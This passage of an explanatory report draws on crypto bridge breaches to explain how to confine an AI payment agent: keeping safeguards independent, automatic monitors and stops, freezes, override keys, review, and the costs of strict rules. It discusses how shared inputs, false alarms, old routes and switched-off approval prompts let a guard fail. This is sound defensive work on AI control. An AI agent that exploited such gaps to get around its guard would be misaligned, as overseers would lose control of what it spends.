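In practice, the keys to a multisig can be far from independent. Ronin needed five of nine signatures. If each key had an independent 5% chance of theft, the chance of losing at least five would be about 1 in 30,000. Yet in 11 of the 72 bridge breaches, attackers obtained enough signers' keys to approve a payment. These breaches lost $1.1 billion, more than any other kind of failure outside the code. Mixin and AFX each had a single operator that kept the signing keys in one place.

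Common causes can arise in several ways:

- **The same library.** Balancer's rounding fault worked on nine networks because they all ran the same code.
- **The same administrator.** One stolen password or one careless employee can change both guards.
- **The same input.** Bybit's signers all relied on one false approval screen.
- **The same author.** A person or model that misunderstands an instruction can build the mistake into both checks.

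OpenZeppelin says the KelpDAO attack would have been ineffective if another organisation had run a second verifier on separate data. Ahmadvand and colleagues judge verifiers' independence by whether they share an organisation, a cloud account, an upstream supplier or the software that reads the source blockchain. They score each group of verifiers by its worst result on these four criteria and don't accept separate blockchain addresses as evidence of independence.

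The bank would make a good second guard for the company because it has its own staff, software and record of payments. But it would still pay a forged invoice in an approved supplier's name if the payment request looked normal. Someone could catch the forgery by phoning the supplier on a number that didn't come from the invoice.

Each additional check also wrongly blocks some payments. If each of the two guards blocks 2% of legitimate payments for unrelated reasons, together they block almost 4%. At 20 payments a day, staff would have to sort out about four blocked payments a week.

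### Watch for trouble and stop automatically

In August 2022, an attacker submitted a fraudulent block to the Rainbow Bridge. OpenZeppelin recounts that an automated watcher challenged the block within 31 seconds, and the bridge reversed it without loss to users. At Ronin that March, by contrast, nobody noticed a theft for six days.

People usually respond too slowly to stop the first payment. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) examines 52 well-documented interventions. A small group of key holders typically contained a breach in about 30 minutes, a council took 60 to 90 minutes, and a vote took days or weeks. These times are measured from the first credible alert, so the full response takes longer. Drift's attackers needed twelve minutes. KelpDAO blocked further activity within the hour, but the $292 million was already gone.

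Whether a stop is fast enough depends on the timing of the attack. *Slow Cleanup, Fast Extraction* (2026) cites a distinction by Zhou and colleagues between the "rescue window", from the deployment of an attack contract to the first harm, and the "incident window", from the first harm to the last. A stop during the rescue window can save everything. If the whole theft takes one transaction, a stop after the first harm saves nothing. A rate cap lengthens the incident window by forcing a thief to take the money gradually, which is why caps and stops work much better together.

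Automatic monitoring works against any fault that produces unusual behaviour, but false alarms can make it unusable. The invoice agent makes about 10,000 payment requests in two years. If an alarm wrongly flags 1% of them and stops the agent each time, it will cause 100 false stops, or about one a week. With a 6% chance of one real failure over the same period, there would be roughly 1,700 false alarms for each real failure. Staff would soon start restarting the agent without checking why it stopped. The company could reserve automatic stops for events that should never happen, such as a payment the bank has recorded but the guard has not, and send less serious anomalies to a person.

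Some blockchains now check for forbidden outcomes before a transaction runs. Elem and Talmon describe the Phylax Credible Layer, in which developers write down states that should never occur and the network's operator simulates each transaction and drops any that would cause one. Linea adopted the system in January 2026, and Euler uses it. The system never blocks a transaction that avoids the forbidden states, but it can't catch a fault that developers didn't list, and users have to trust the operator to apply the rules.

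### Keep a tested way to freeze and recover

Once money has left, recovery depends on whether anyone has the power to freeze it. The results in recent breaches vary widely:

| Breach | Amount taken | Response | Frozen or recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cetus, May 2025 | $223M | Sui's validators refused transactions from two of the attacker's addresses | $162M (73%) |
| Balancer, November 2025 | More than $120M | StakeWise cancelled its tokens in the thief's wallet and reissued them | $20.7M (about 17%) |
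| Beets, November 2025 | About $3M | The Sonic blockchain froze suspected addresses within two hours | About 21% |
| KelpDAO, April 2026 | $292M | A council on the Arbitrum blockchain seized funds two days later | About $71M (24%) |
| Binance, October 2026 | $6.36B | Token issuers and others froze assets, some within 40 minutes | About $3B (just under half) |

StakeWise's figure covers only its own tokens, and others recovered more from the Balancer breach. In the Cetus case, validators, the operators who process Sui's transactions, first froze the money by refusing to move it. Elem and Talmon report that a vote to recover it then passed with 90.9% of the stake in favour, while the Sui Foundation abstained. A multisig needing four of six signatures held the recovered money for distribution.

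The form in which thieves hold stolen money can matter more than how quickly anyone responds. After the Binance theft, the issuer Tether froze $971 million of its dollar tokens 37 minutes after the main transfers, and Circle froze $823 million three minutes later. But about $2.4 billion was in ether and bitcoin, which no issuer can freeze. For the same reason, the company in the invoice example can choose payment methods that give its bank some chance of recalling the money.

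A freeze can also be incomplete. Sonic's freeze blocked direct transfers from the attacker's addresses, but signed approvals still worked, so the attacker moved 78.5% of the money through another address. Balancer's developers couldn't stop the theft from one group of pools because their power to pause those pools had expired by design. In a newer group, the power was still active, and they used it after an automated alert.

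These failures are reasons to test a stop before relying on it. When attackers hit the lender Radiant in October 2024, its council needed almost two hours to pause the protocol on every affected blockchain, and the theft reached about $50 million. A rehearsal might have shortened the delay. Ahmadvand and colleagues don't give an untested manual pause their top mark. The invoice company could stop its agent without warning twice a year, time the stop, and check whether payments already in progress still go out.

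Designers can't count on recovering lost funds, because recovery sometimes depends on luck or goodwill. In August 2024, automated traders got ahead of an attack on the Ronin bridge and about $14 million came back, while the bridge's own pause took up to 40 minutes.

### The price of a power to stop

If operators can override the rules, the key they use to do so can be stolen. In ten of the 72 bridge breaches, someone stole or misused an administrative key, at a cost of $176 million. A stolen key that can only stop payments lets the thief disrupt the business, but one that can also change the rules or move funds could let the thief take all its money. Ahmadvand and colleagues therefore advise operators to keep the keys that stop a bridge separate from those that move its assets.

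Any of several employees could be allowed to stop the invoice agent, while restarting it could require two people. A malicious employee could still stop it repeatedly and delay payments to suppliers. An unlimited stop has a similar effect in DeFi, where users can't withdraw their deposits while it lasts.

Elem and Talmon express the choice as a sum:

expected cost = standing cost of the power + Σ chance of each breach × (time to contain it × rate of loss + disruption from the stop)

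They describe the terms as aids to thinking, since nobody can measure most of them precisely. But the formula shows how a cap changes the choice. Without one, the rate of loss may be millions of dollars a minute, which favours giving one person the power to act alone. If the invoice agent can lose at most $10,000 a day, waiting another hour for a second person costs little, so the company can use a slower, safer arrangement.

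The same study finds that councils achieved 54% containment on average, compared with 38% for smaller groups of key holders, and recommends councils as the best compromise. The evidence is thin, because only nine of the 52 cases involved a council and the breaches differed. Votes achieved 88%, but in only five cases, and several of those were recoveries after someone else had already frozen the money.

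A successful override can also create legal trouble. Nine of the twelve members of Arbitrum's council voted to seize the KelpDAO money, according to index.vn. The council then used its administrative privileges to move 30,766 ether without the holder's consent, Bankless reports. On 1 May, people with unpaid court judgments against North Korea, whose hackers were the suspected thieves, obtained an order that blocked the money's release. ForkLog reports that the order treated Arbitrum's community of token holders as a general partnership, whose members can be personally liable for its debts.

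The token holders voted to release the money anyway, and Aave's company asked the court to lift the order, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery*. index.vn reports that a judge later allowed a vote to move the ether to a wallet the company controls, and protected participants from liability for the transfer. The thieves would probably have kept the $71 million without the seizure, but the council's power to take it also gave other claimants someone to sue.

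Some teams decide the power isn't worth keeping. After recovering stolen tokens, StakeWise started a vote to give up its ability to cancel and reissue them. This would remove a target for thieves, but it would also prevent StakeWise from repeating the rescue. Elem and Talmon suggest letting such powers expire only after the code has met stated security conditions, and requiring councils to renew their mandates regularly. Balancer's expiry dates were fixed and didn't depend on whether the code was safe.

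### Review the settings, keys and screens along with the code

Many weaknesses outside the code are visible to anyone who looks for them. Ahmadvand and colleagues wrote 26 scored questions about how a bridge is set up, such as how many signers must approve a payment and how soon an upgrade takes effect. They examined 29 past breaches in which the code had worked as written. In 21 of them, public blockchain data from before the attack showed a weakness that the researchers class as fatal. Those 21 breaches account for 84% of the money lost in all 29.

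The researchers devised the questions after studying the same breaches, so the result doesn't show that the questions predict new ones. They also didn't study any unbreached bridges for comparison, so they can't say how often a bridge with a "fatal" weakness survives. Still, the checks are cheap compared with the losses, and several only require reading the current settings.

Blockchain data can't help with the other eight breaches, which began in software that relayed messages (five), the storage of signing keys (two) and a website (one). When the researchers assessed 37 live tokens, operators most often objected that a key that appeared to belong to one person had extra protection that wasn't publicly visible. Outsiders couldn't confirm this. A reviewer of the invoice guard should therefore ask the company to demonstrate how it protects its administrator account, including who can reset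 the password.

Approval screens need the same attention. Hacken recommends that signers use dedicated devices, not the laptops they use for email. The invoice company could show anyone approving a large payment the payee and amount in its bank's own app, so that a fault in the guard's screen can't mislead them.

### Repeat the review, retire old versions and pay for reports

A review describes the system only as it was at the time. When Ahmadvand and colleagues repeated 135 assessments on nine bridge routes after three weeks, two of them needed a new investigation because the bridge had changed. At that rate, nearly a quarter of the assessments would be out of date within a year, though two changes are too few for a firm estimate. Their monitoring tool starts a new assessment whenever someone changes an important setting. OpenZeppelin recommends comparing every upgrade with the last version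 that auditors reviewed.

Fully reviewing every new model, prompt and tool would be slow, so the company could rerun all its automated tests after each change and bring in outside reviewers only when the rules, the payment routes or the people in charge change. This saves money but misses some combinations, as the reviewers of Euler's repair did.

Developers also need to shut old versions down completely, which Raydium failed to do. When the invoice company replaces its guard, it should cancel the old guard's bank credentials and then try a payment through the old route to confirm that it fails. Most of the work is finding everything that still depends on the old version.

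A bug bounty can find code errors that reviewers missed, although researchers haven't managed to measure its effect on breaches. A company with a private guard can invite testers to attack a copy connected to an account with no real money. The company should let them report weak settings as well as faulty code. Someone also has to read the reports, many of which will be wrong.

### When stricter rules cost more than they save

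A designer could keep tightening the rules, but each restriction blocks some useful work, as the read-only permissions in the LEANGUARD tests did.

For the invoice guard, halving the daily limit to $5,000 would halve the $30,000 loss in the nine out of ten failures where the limit holds. With a 6% chance of failure over two years, this saves roughly $810 on average (0.06 × 0.9 × $15,000). But if the company owes more than $5,000 on 400 of the 500 working days in that time, and an employee spends $10 worth of time on each of those days paying the rest by hand, the stricter limit costs $4,000, about five times what it saves. Separating the agent's account from the $2 million saves far more and blocks much less.

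Strict rules can also increase risk by leading people to turn them off, as three developers did with their coding agents' approval requests. A moderate rule that stays on may protect a company better than a strict one that its employees switch off.

### Questions for judging a claim that an agent is safely confined

Someone without access to the code can still learn a lot by asking:

1. If the guard failed completely tonight, how much could the agent spend, send or delete before anyone noticed?
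2. Which routes to the money or data don't pass through the guard, including old ones?
3. Who can change the rules, how soon does a change take effect, and who else would see it in time to object?
4. Where does the guard get the facts it relies on, and who can alter them?
5. Which libraries, administrators, inputs and authors do the separate safeguards share?
6. Who can stop the agent, how long did it take in the last rehearsal, and what could nobody reverse afterwards?
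7. What exactly did the reviewers examine, and what has changed since?
8. How often does the guard block legitimate work, and what do employees do when that happens?
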